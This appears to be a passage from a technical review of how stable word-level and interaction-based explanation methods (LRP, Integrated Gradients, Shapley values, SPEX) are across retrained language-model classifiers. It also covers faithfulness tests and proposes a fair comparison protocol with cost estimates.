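Training many models does not isolate the effect of the seed if the runs also differ in other ways. Bensmail trained 1,000 models for each split of the data into training and test sets, far more than anyone else, and found that their SHAP explanations formed clusters. For logistic regression, however, the clusters came from differences in regularisation, which limits the size of the coefficients. Bensmail varied the regularisation parameter from 0.01 to 100, where higher values mean weaker limits. In one split of the breast cancer data, the 556 models with values up to about 1.7 formed a cluster, and the other 444 models all had higher values. When Bensmail fixed the parameter at 1, the clusters disappeared in every split.

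The abstract nevertheless states that variation in the settings does not explain the differences. Bensmail's control experiment shows that it does for logistic regression, because training was deterministic and changing only the seed could not have produced different models. The random forests also varied in settings such as the number and depth of the trees.

The clustering exaggerates the contrast. Bensmail describes the explanations as lying along a smooth curve, but the procedure divides even a continuous range into two to eight clusters unless all the explanations are nearly identical.

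The models also did not always agree on the label. For the same benign tumour, a model from one cluster gave a 0.15 probability of malignancy and a model from the other gave 0.999. This case would not be concordant by the standard of the CamemBERT studies. Bensmail's results show that changes in settings can alter explanations, but they provide little evidence about the effect of the seed or about which method is more stable.

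### Whether any ordering recurs

| Study | Models and training runs | Most to least stable | Same labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madhyastha and Jain | Convolutional networks and LSTMs, 10 seeds | No ranking of attention, gradients and LIME | Not required |
| Wu and Ong | BERT, 2 runs | Gradient times input and gradient, LRP, attention tracing | Not required |
| Zafar and colleagues | Four encoders, 2 runs each | Gradient and SmoothGrad, Kernel SHAP, IG | Yes |
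| Ferrando and colleagues | BERT, 10 pre-training seeds | ALTI, gradient methods including IG | No check described |
| Kamp and colleagues | BERT and ModernBERT, 10 seeds each | LIME first overall; IG's position depends on the task | Not required |
| Watson and colleagues | Image networks, several runs | SHAP, IG | Not required |
| Bensmail | Logistic regression and random forests, 1,000 runs per split | SHAP only | Not required |

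SHAP ranked above IG in one study of text and one of images, and this is the only ordering that clearly recurs. But IG was among the most consistent methods on Kamp and colleagues' random sequences. The two studies with this ordering also have weaknesses that could affect IG in particular. Zafar and colleagues used vector lengths, and Watson and colleagues' comparison is sensitive to tiny systematic differences.

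None of the studies compares LRP with IG or Shapley values. Wu and Ong found plain gradients slightly more stable than LRP, and Zafar and colleagues found them clearly more stable than IG. But the two studies used different measures, datasets and training procedures, so their results cannot be combined to rank LRP against IG.

The evidence does not support the claim that extra computation by itself makes explanations more stable. IG needs many gradient calculations per text, but it was usually less stable than a single gradient. Shapley values are more promising, because their estimates were close to the gradient in stability despite the estimation noise and found important words much more reliably. A proper test would repeat the comparison with enough samples and with many equivalent models, such as the sets that Loncour and colleagues selected from 200 training runs. All the language models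 in the table are classifiers, so the results do not show how the methods would compare on a model that writes text.

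## Explanations that say more than one score per word

Almost all the methods compared so far produce one score per word or token. In 2023, Bogaert and colleagues suspected that this simple format adds to the dependence on the random seed. They proposed adapting the format to the complexity of the model, though they expected the result to be harder for people to read. Researchers could test this with several richer formats, which do not all affect stability in the same way.

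### Three ways an explanation can be simple

In *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*, Bogaert and Standaert classify explanations by three numbers, (t, d, o):

- t is the number of words that share a score. At t = 1 each word has its own, and at t = 2 each pair does. The pairs can be ordered, so that "not bad" differs from "bad, not".
- d is the number of values that each word or group of words receives.
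- o is the order of the statistics that summarise the explanations from different seeds. At o = 1 the reader sees only the mean, and at o = 2 also the variance.

An average LRP map is a (1, 1, 1) explanation, the simplest kind, because it is word-level, univariate and first-order. An average map from IG or Shapley values is also (1, 1, 1), however many model runs it takes. IG scores each number in an embedding separately, but this doesn't make the explanation more complex, because those numbers mean nothing to a reader.

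Bogaert and Standaert became interested in richer formats after comparing CamemBERT with a logistic regression on linguistic features. In their example texts, the signal (the variance between words in the average map) was always lower for CamemBERT. Different seeds highlighted different words, so the average became flatter as they added models. Part of the gap remained after they cut CamemBERT's maps to as many words as the simple model's and rescaled the scores to add up to 1. They conclude that explanations of models like CamemBERT may need to go beyond (1, 1, 1) to be as good as those of simple models, unless another simple explanation method does better. But they tested only one task with one method, and a flat map can be correct if the model uses many words.

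Increasing d would separate contributions that a single score adds together. Suppose a word gets 0.3 for being an adjective and 0.1 for being long under one model, and 0.1 and 0.3 under another. The total is 0.4 under both models, so the word's score is stable even though the two separate values change. The number of values can also grow quickly. Bogaert gives the example of showing the attention between every two words in each attention head. For a 50-word text and a layer with 12 heads, that is 30,000 values.

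### Interaction scores

Increasing t gives interaction scores. There are several definitions, and the simplest assigns a group of words whatever part of the output its smaller subgroups do not explain. If v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present, the score of a pair is

I(i, j) = v(i, j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅),

where ∅ stands for a text with no words. For a larger group T, the general formula is

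I(T) = Σ over all S inside T of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · v(S).

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words rate both "never" and "fails" as positive, although the positive meaning comes from their combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output is 0 without either word, −1 with only one of them, and 1 with both. Each word then has a score of −1, and the pair has a score of 3, because the output with both words is 3 higher than the sum of their separate scores. The Shapley value of each word is 0.5, which hides that each is negative without the other.

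Calculating every interaction score quickly becomes impractical. A 100-word text has about 79 million groups of up to five words, and earlier methods, which went through all the groups up to a chosen size, could handle only about 20 words. SPEX can handle about 1,000 because it assumes that only a few groups matter and that most of these are small. It works with Fourier coefficients, another kind of interaction score. The coefficient F(T) is the average output over all partial texts, counted as positive when an even number of the words in T are present and as negative when an odd number are. SPEX finds the large coefficients as follows:

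1. It replaces selected words with a mask token, in thousands of different patterns, and records the model's output for each.
2. The patterns have a structure that collapses the coefficients into a few hundred sums. If large coefficients are rare, many of these sums contain only one.
3. To find out which group a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the patterns with certain words switched from masked to unmasked or the reverse. This changes the coefficient's sign if an odd number of the switched words belong to its group. The sequence of sign changes identifies the group, and an error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over noisy channels, corrects some of the errors.
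4. It uses the coefficients found so far to separate the remaining sums and repeats the search until nothing changes.

The result is a short formula that predicts the output for any partial text. It can also be used to calculate other interaction scores or Shapley values. On long inputs, the formula predicted outputs up to 20% better than methods that give each word one score.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for a 100-word text. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It runs the model on random partial texts, fits a set of small decision trees to the outputs, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

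For text, both papers explain only one trained version of each model, so they don't show how stable interaction scores are across seeds. Both methods also choose masking patterns at random, which could add estimation noise. Both papers acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than word scores.

### A 50-word text with two possible pairs

Retrained models might all rely on the same key word but combine it with different words depending on the random seed. For example, suppose a text has 50 words, and xᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if not. One model computes x₁·x₂ and another computes x₁·x₃. Both output 1 for the full text.

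| Model | Shapley values of words 1, 2 and 3 | Score of pair 1–2 | Score of pair 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁·x₃ | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

All other words and pairs score zero. The mean Shapley value is 0.02 in both maps, so the correlation between them is

(0.25 − 50 · 0.02²) / (0.5 − 50 · 0.02²) = 0.23 / 0.48 ≈ 0.48.

The correlation over the 1,225 pairs is −1/1224, or practically zero. Switching to pair scores makes the explanations look much less stable, although the models are the same.

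Yet the pair scores are more exact. A reader can tell from them that deleting word 2 lowers the first model's output from 1 to 0, whereas subtracting word 2's Shapley value would give 0.5. The word scores correlate better because word 1 has the same score under both models and the scores leave out what it combines with.

A correlation of zero also understates the similarity between two models that share a word, because pairs 1–2 and 1–3 count as no more alike than pairs 1–2 and 40–41. Fourier coefficients partly reflect the overlap, since a product of two words also has a coefficient for each word separately. Over all 50 words and 1,225 pairs, the two models' coefficients have a correlation of about 0.33, which is also the correlation between their outputs over all possible partial texts. The measured stability of a richer format therefore depends on the kind of interaction score used.

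### When interaction scores look more stable

Shapley values can be calculated from interaction scores by dividing each group's score equally among its words:

φᵢ = Σ over all T that contain i of I(T) / |T|

This follows from the conversion formulas that Butler and colleagues list. In the "never fails" example, each word gets a Shapley value of −1 + 3/2 = 0.5. Two retrained models with identical interaction scores for groups of every size must therefore have identical Shapley values.

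The reverse does not hold. The models x₁·x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 have the same Shapley values, 0.5 and 0.5, but different interaction scores.

The formula also limits how much the word scores can change. A change in a group's score is split among its words, and changes from different groups can cancel. The absolute changes in the Shapley values therefore never add up to more than the absolute changes in the interaction scores. In the 50-word example, the absolute changes add up to 1 for the words and 2 for the pairs.

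The guarantee holds only if the table covers groups of every size, and a 50-word text has about 10¹⁵ groups. Two models can have identical tables up to pairs but different Shapley values. For example, x₁·x₂·x₃ and x₁·x₂·x₄ both score zero for every single word and every pair, but their Shapley values differ for words 3 and 4.

Interaction scores can still have a higher correlation than Shapley values, because correlation compares the changes with the size of the scores. Suppose every retrained model checks whether quotation marks are balanced. Let x₁ stand for the opening mark and x₂ for the closing mark, and let the models compute

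x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂,

which is 1 if exactly one of the marks is present and 0 otherwise. In a text with both marks, each mark adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so both Shapley values are zero. Now suppose that one model also adds 0.1 for word 3 and another adds 0.1 for word 4. Only this small, seed-dependent part remains in the Shapley values, and their correlation over 50 tokens is −0.02. The pair scores are identical under both models, with −2 for the two quotation marks and zero for everything else. If the 50 single-token scores are included, the correlation is still 0.998.

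This example supports the 2023 hypothesis because the format is so simple that it shows only the models' differences and not what they share. The example with pairs 1–2 and 1–3 contradicts it because the simple format hides a difference. Experiments are needed to determine which case is more typical of fine-tuned language models.

Butler and colleagues provide a little indirect evidence that complete cancellation, as with the quotation marks, may be uncommon. In their samples of film reviews and captioned images, large interactions usually came with large coefficients for smaller groups of the same words. When they removed one word from an important group, the remaining group was also important more than 80% of the time. The quotation marks break this pattern because the pair has a large Fourier coefficient and the single marks have none. Partial cancellation is still possible, though, and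 the samples do not show whether models trained with different seeds share their large interactions.

### Describing the variation, including clusters

The third number in the classification, o, concerns what a reader learns about the variation between seeds. Bogaert and Standaert suggest that higher-order statistics could turn some of the apparent noise into useful signal. This would happen if different maps corresponded to different reasonable views of a text, like those of different human annotators. Bogaert and colleagues later compared the models' explanations with those of human readers and found that the models' were not systematically more variable, but similar amounts of variation do not imply similar views.

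Variances alone may not be enough to show separate views. Suppose half of 100 retrained models compute x₁·x₂ and the other half x₁·x₃. The average Shapley values are 0.5 for word 1 and 0.25 each for words 2 and 3, although no model uses all three words. Reporting the variances as well shows that the scores of words 2 and 3 vary, but not that each model uses exactly one of them. The means and variances would be the same if each model included or omitted words 2 and 3 independently at random, in which case some models would use both words and others neither.

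Covariances show whether two scores rise and fall together, so they would distinguish these cases, but a 50-word text has 1,225 of them. Sorting the maps into clusters gives a shorter description: half of the models rely on words 1 and 2, and half on words 1 and 3. Bogaert proposes looking for such groups, though he saw none in the one text he plotted.

If the models fall into clear groups, describing those groups would make the explanation depend less on the seed, even though the models would still disagree. Another 100 training runs would produce the same two groups, usually with between 40% and 60% of the models in each. Like an average over models, this description shows what the training procedure tends to produce. But someone could also check which group the deployed model belongs to, to learn which words it uses and how common that choice is.

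A description of this kind takes more effort to read because, as Loncour and colleagues note, interpreting a distribution of explanations means processing more information than interpreting a single one. Two groups of maps are manageable, but if the maps vary continuously, there may be no description that is both short and accurate.

### Learned features and the seed of the explainer

An explanation can also use features inside the model instead of words. A common tool for finding these features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a language model's internal vectors. It learns a dictionary of directions and approximates each vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then label a direction based on the texts that activate it most strongly, for example "mentions tennis". Such a feature could represent a property of a whole passage, which a single word's score can't.

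However, the autoencoder has its own training seed, so training it again on the same language model may produce different features. This variation comes from the explainer, like estimation noise in sampled Shapley values, and does not measure how much the language model would change if it were retrained.

Variation between runs seems to depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-feature autoencoder five times on sentences from a reasoning model. They paired the features of each two runs and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was above 0.7. On average, 93.3% of the features matched. They contrast this with the roughly 30% that Paulo and Belrose reported for large autoencoders. The 15 features are broad categories of reasoning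 steps, so the higher stability comes with much less detail.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that large dictionaries also contain a stable core. In their theory, autoencoders first recover the features that are most common in the training data, and larger autoencoders add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. In dictionaries of 4,096 directions, about 70% of the directions had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. These comparisons vary the dictionary size or the training data, not only the seed, so the percentages are not directly comparable with those for retrained autoencoders.

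None of these experiments retrained the language model. A study that retrained it and trained a new autoencoder for each version would mix variation from the model with variation from the autoencoder. Using one autoencoder for all the versions would remove the autoencoder's variation, but its features might fit some versions worse than others, because full fine-tuning changes the internal vectors that the autoencoder describes.

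## What a fair comparison of methods would need

Suppose an explanation method scores each word by its number of letters. The scores don't depend on the model, so every retrained model gets the same map and the MCWME is exactly 1, which indicates perfect stability. But nobody could learn anything about a model from such a map.

Other stability measures have the same weakness. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that a constant explanation is the least sensitive to small changes in the input. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a reliability index of 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between explanations before and after a small change, such as retraining with another seed. A constant explanation has Δ = 0 and gets the top score of 1. In their experiments, gradient-based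 and Shapley-based methods were often unreliable, while measures such as mutual information scored consistently higher. But mutual information describes how closely a feature and the output are related over a whole dataset, and Sengupta and colleagues list it as a reference that doesn't explain individual predictions. They intend the index to complement tests of faithfulness.

Real methods may produce maps that depend only partly on the model. Suppose a method gives extra relevance to the first and last words regardless of the model. If this fixed pattern has variance C across words and is uncorrelated with the rest of the map, it raises the correlation between two models' maps from S/(S + N) to (S + C)/(S + C + N). With S = N = 1 and C = 2, the correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.75, although the models have not changed.

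### The random-weights test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this problem by explaining the same input under a trained network and under a copy with random weights. If the two saliency maps are similar, the method reveals little about what the network learned. They randomised the layers of image classifiers all at once, one at a time, or cumulatively from the output downwards. Maps from the plain gradient changed substantially, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector.

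With signed scores, the rank correlation between the IG maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights, but with absolute values it stayed high. Adebayo and colleagues explain that IG and gradient times input both multiply by the input, so the input's pattern remains in the map however the weights change. Something similar could happen with text, because fine-tuning probably changes the word embeddings very little.

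Zafar and colleagues applied the test to text classifiers, but randomised only the layers above the encoder. The table compares the overlap between the top quarters of the maps with the overlap they found between two trained models. All figures are averages over their 16 combinations of encoder and dataset.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained head | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
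| Gradient | 68% | 69% | −1 |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% | 3 |
| IG | 56% | 50% | 6 |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% | 36 |

Zafar and colleagues trained at most the last two layers of each encoder, so the other layers were identical in every model they compared. Using an untrained head made almost no difference to the plain gradient, so its stability probably comes from the encoder. For Kernel SHAP, an untrained head removed more than half of the overlap, so its stability is more informative.

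However, this test alone cannot rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random noise gets nearly the best possible result, because two noisy maps are unrelated whatever the weights. In their experiments on images, several versions of LRP did worse on the random-weights test than the gradient, gradient times input and IG, but clearly better on a test that hides parts of the image and measures the effect on the output. They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized, because if the layers that keep their weights do not respond to some part of the input, the random layers above them cannot respond to it either. The same argument applies to Zafar and colleagues' test, because the encoder kept its weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports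 that the result of the random-weights test also depends on the task and the data.

Combining the test with a measure of stability rules out both random scores, which are unstable, and the letter-counting map, which does not change when the weights do. But a program could still pass both checks by measuring the model's accuracy, then printing a ready-made map if the accuracy is high and random scores if it is low. Detecting this requires comparing the program's maps with what the model does when the text changes.

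### Testing faithfulness

Greater stability counts in favour of a more complex method only if the method is also at least as faithful as the simpler one. The usual tests of faithfulness delete words. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the model's confidence after removing the highest-scoring words, and *sufficiency* is the drop after removing everything else. If a model is 95% confident in its label, 40% confident without the top words and 90% confident with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses both measures, with between 10% and 50% of the tokens, because they take little compute and, in an earlier comparison with four other measures, favoured more faithful explanations.

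Yeh and colleagues instead test whether the scores predict the size of the change. For a random change I to the input x, and scores φ that apply per unit of change, they define infidelity as

E[ ( I · φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ],

the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual drop in output. In the film-review example with the output x₁ + x₁·x₂, the Shapley values for "very good" are 1.5 for "good" and 0.5 for "very". Deleting "good" lowers the output by 2, deleting "very" lowers it by 1, and deleting both lowers it by 2. The predicted drops are 1.5, 0.5 and 2, so infidelity is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.17. Scores of 1 and 1 would give 0.33.

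The choice of changes can determine which method wins, so a comparison that relied on one test would have its result partly built into its design. If the test deletes only one word at a time, scores of 2 and 1 are perfect, even though they add up to more than the output. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient has the lowest infidelity when the changes are tiny, and that Shapley values do when the test deletes random groups of words with the weights that Kernel SHAP uses.

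Deletion tests face several other objections. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* divides faithfulness into agreement, meaning that the scores predict the effects of changes to the input, and validity, meaning that training prepared the model for inputs changed in this way. Deleting words usually violates validity, which restates Hase and colleagues' objection. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results also depend on whether one masks or replaces the words, so a comparison should delete words in the same way for every method. *Noiser* (2025) objects that full deletion treats all the selected words alike. If one map gives two words scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, deleting the top word has the same effect for both. *Noiser* therefore hides parts of each word's vector in proportion to the word's score.

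Deletion scores are also hard to compare between models, as *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with toy models. Suppose one model outputs 1 only if two words are both present, another outputs 1 if either is present, and both output 0 otherwise. If the words are deleted one at a time, the first model's output falls to 0 after the first deletion and stays there, while the second model's output falls to 0 only after the second deletion. The average drop from the original output is 1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, whichever word is deleted first. Retrained models could differ in this way too, so a study should compare the methods within each model and then average the differences across models.

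Results can depend on the test used. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), attributions beat random rankings for 91% of the outputs when the test deleted tokens, but for only 78% when it inserted them. Checking whether the scores add up to the output cannot replace these tests. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to make the scores add up pass this check automatically, and in *The Attribution Contract* the size of the error in the sum was only weakly related to performance on the other tests.

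Zafar and colleagues found that even with an untrained head, every method usually did better than random on their deletion test. For BERT on sentences from film reviews, deleting tokens in the order given by Kernel SHAP changed the predicted label after 26% were removed, compared with 49% for a random order. They count this as a failure, but a faithful method should find the words that affect a model's output even when the model is untrained. The result does show that a good deletion score doesn't prove the model learned to use the highlighted words.

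When the test compares interaction scores with single-word scores, it also has to delete the same number of words for each. Three pairs can contain up to six words, so deleting the top three pairs would usually do more damage than deleting the top three words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adjusts how many pairs it selects so that both formats change the same number of tokens.

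### Choices that could create a false difference

Even with the same models and texts, several choices can make one method look more stable than another:

- **Signs.** Chefer and colleagues' version of LRP produces no negative scores, while IG and Shapley values do. A study should either remove the negative part from all the maps or use a version of LRP that keeps it.
- **Combining the parts of an embedding.** For BERT on film-review sentences, IG needed to delete 38% of the tokens to change the label when Zafar and colleagues used vector lengths, but 71% when they used a signed sum. A random order needed 61%. This choice alone moved IG from well above chance to below it.
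- **The baseline.** IG and Shapley values should start from the same one. Zafar and colleagues used the embedding of the "unknown word" token for both.
- **Word pieces.** In one of Zafar and colleagues' examples, the top tokens under one model include both "def" and "##tly", the two pieces of "deftly". Whether one adds, averages or separates such pieces affects the overlap, so every method needs the same rule.
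- **Text length and sampling.** Zafar and colleagues gave Kernel SHAP 2,048 samples plus two per token. That is about 110 samples per token for a 19-token sentence, but only 11 for a 227-token review. Shapley values could therefore seem less stable for long texts even if the models agreed equally well.
- **The measure of agreement.** Halving all of a method's scores also halves the distance between its maps, but leaves their correlation unchanged. Hwang and colleagues found that distances often suggested stability when the top features changed almost as much as in randomly generated rankings. They recommend comparing each measure with its value for random explanations.

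### Separating estimation noise from training randomness

Suppose the signal variance S and the variance between seeds N are both 1. The exact scores of two retrained models then have a correlation of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. If a sampling method adds estimation noise with a variance of 0.5, the correlation falls to 1/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.40, although the models are unchanged. A deterministic method with the same signal but more variation between seeds, say N = 1.2, would have a correlation of 1/(1 + 1.2) = 0.45 and would wrongly appear more stable than the sampling method.

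Explaining the same model twice reveals the problem, because the correlation between the two maps is only (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.80. Dividing 0.40 by 0.80 gives 0.50, the correlation for the exact scores. Statisticians call this division the correction for attenuation. For an MCWME based on many models, the divisor is the square root of 0.80, by the same approximation that relates the MCWME to the pairwise correlation.

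The correction works poorly when the estimates are very noisy. Dividing by the 0.37 that Yang and colleagues measured for Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples makes any error in the measured correlation 2.7 times as large. Averaging several runs is safer. In the example, averaging five runs reduces the estimation noise from 0.5 to 0.1 and brings the correlation to 0.48 before any correction.

Each run also needs its own random draws, since shared draws would inflate the apparent stability.

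### A protocol and its cost

A fair comparison could follow these steps:

1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model with 200 seeds and select 100 equivalent models before explaining anything.
2. Choose 100 concordant texts for each task, including one task with a known answer, such as telling "John" from "James".
3. Explain every text under every model with LRP, IG and Shapley values, and with the plain gradient as a reference. Run any method that samples at least twice per model.
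4. Add the letter-counting map and random scores as controls. Their MCWME should be 1 and about 0.
5. Repeat the random-weights test and measure faithfulness with several kinds of deletion, the same for every method.
6. For each text, subtract one method's MCWME from the other's, and test whether the average difference is zero.

Restricting step 2 to concordant texts can matter a great deal. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) altered images instead of retraining models, and in some conditions the label changed in up to 99% of the pairs. They too compare explanations only when the label stays the same, and they mention a stricter rule that would also require similar confidence. That rule would also be useful for retrained models.

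The paired differences in step 6 make the comparison more precise because some texts have more stable explanations than others under any method. Suppose MCWME varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the two methods' values correlate at 0.8 across texts. With 100 texts per method, the standard error of the difference is 0.021 if the methods explain different texts, but 0.009 if they explain the same ones. A difference of 0.03 would be clear only in the second case. These standard errors account for the choice of texts, but accounting for the choice of seeds would also require resampling the models.

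With 100 models and 100 texts, each method has to produce 10,000 maps:

| Method | Work per map | Total for one task |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1 run of the method | 10,000 runs |
| IG with 50 steps | 50 gradient computations | 500,000 gradient computations |
| Shapley values with 1,000 samples | 1,000 runs of the model | 10 million runs, or 20 million with a repeat |

LRP would take about 40 minutes at the speed Bogaert and colleagues reported. Shapley values with 1,000 samples would take about 46 hours at the speed Yang and colleagues measured, or nearly four days with a repeat, but 1,000 samples are probably too few. Yang and colleagues' more accurate method, which uses 25 random orders of the words, would take about 21 days, or 43 with a repeat. It would need 85 million runs of the model for texts as long as the press articles that Loncour and colleagues used, which average 339 tokens.

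Short texts avoid much of this computation. A ten-word sentence has only 1,024 subsets, so computing exact Shapley values takes little more work than estimating them from 1,000 samples, and it removes the estimation noise. This approach would work for the sentences with "John" and "James". Short sentences from film reviews would extend it to a real task, but would not show how the methods compare on longer texts.

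### Models beyond small classifiers

Anyone can fine-tune an open model with many seeds, but testing the effect of randomness in pre-training requires models that have been pre-trained more than once. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides such models for Pythia, a family of text-generating models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determines the initial weights and how the training documents are grouped into batches.

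Fine-tuning each of the ten versions of one size with ten seeds would give 100 models and separate the effect of chance in pre-training from its effect in fine-tuning. Suppose maps correlate at 0.50 when the models share a pre-training run and at 0.30 when they do not. Under the simple additive model of scores, 30% of the variance is then common to all models, 20% comes from pre-training and 50% comes from fine-tuning.

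The models would still have to be equivalent. van der Wal and colleagues found that two of the ten runs at the largest size became unstable and performed worse, so a study would have to leave them out. Before fine-tuning, models with different seeds often chose different answers to multiple-choice questions, and their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Concordant texts could therefore be rare unless the task is easy. The LRP method would also have to change, because Chefer and colleagues read the scores from a classification token, which these models do not have. AttnLRP already works for text-generating models.

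MultiBERTs, a set of 25 versions of BERT with different pre-training seeds, is closer to the CamemBERT experiments. Fine-tuning each version with four seeds would again give 100 models. Larger models are harder to study this way. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained from different seeds, but the group that trained them has not released them.
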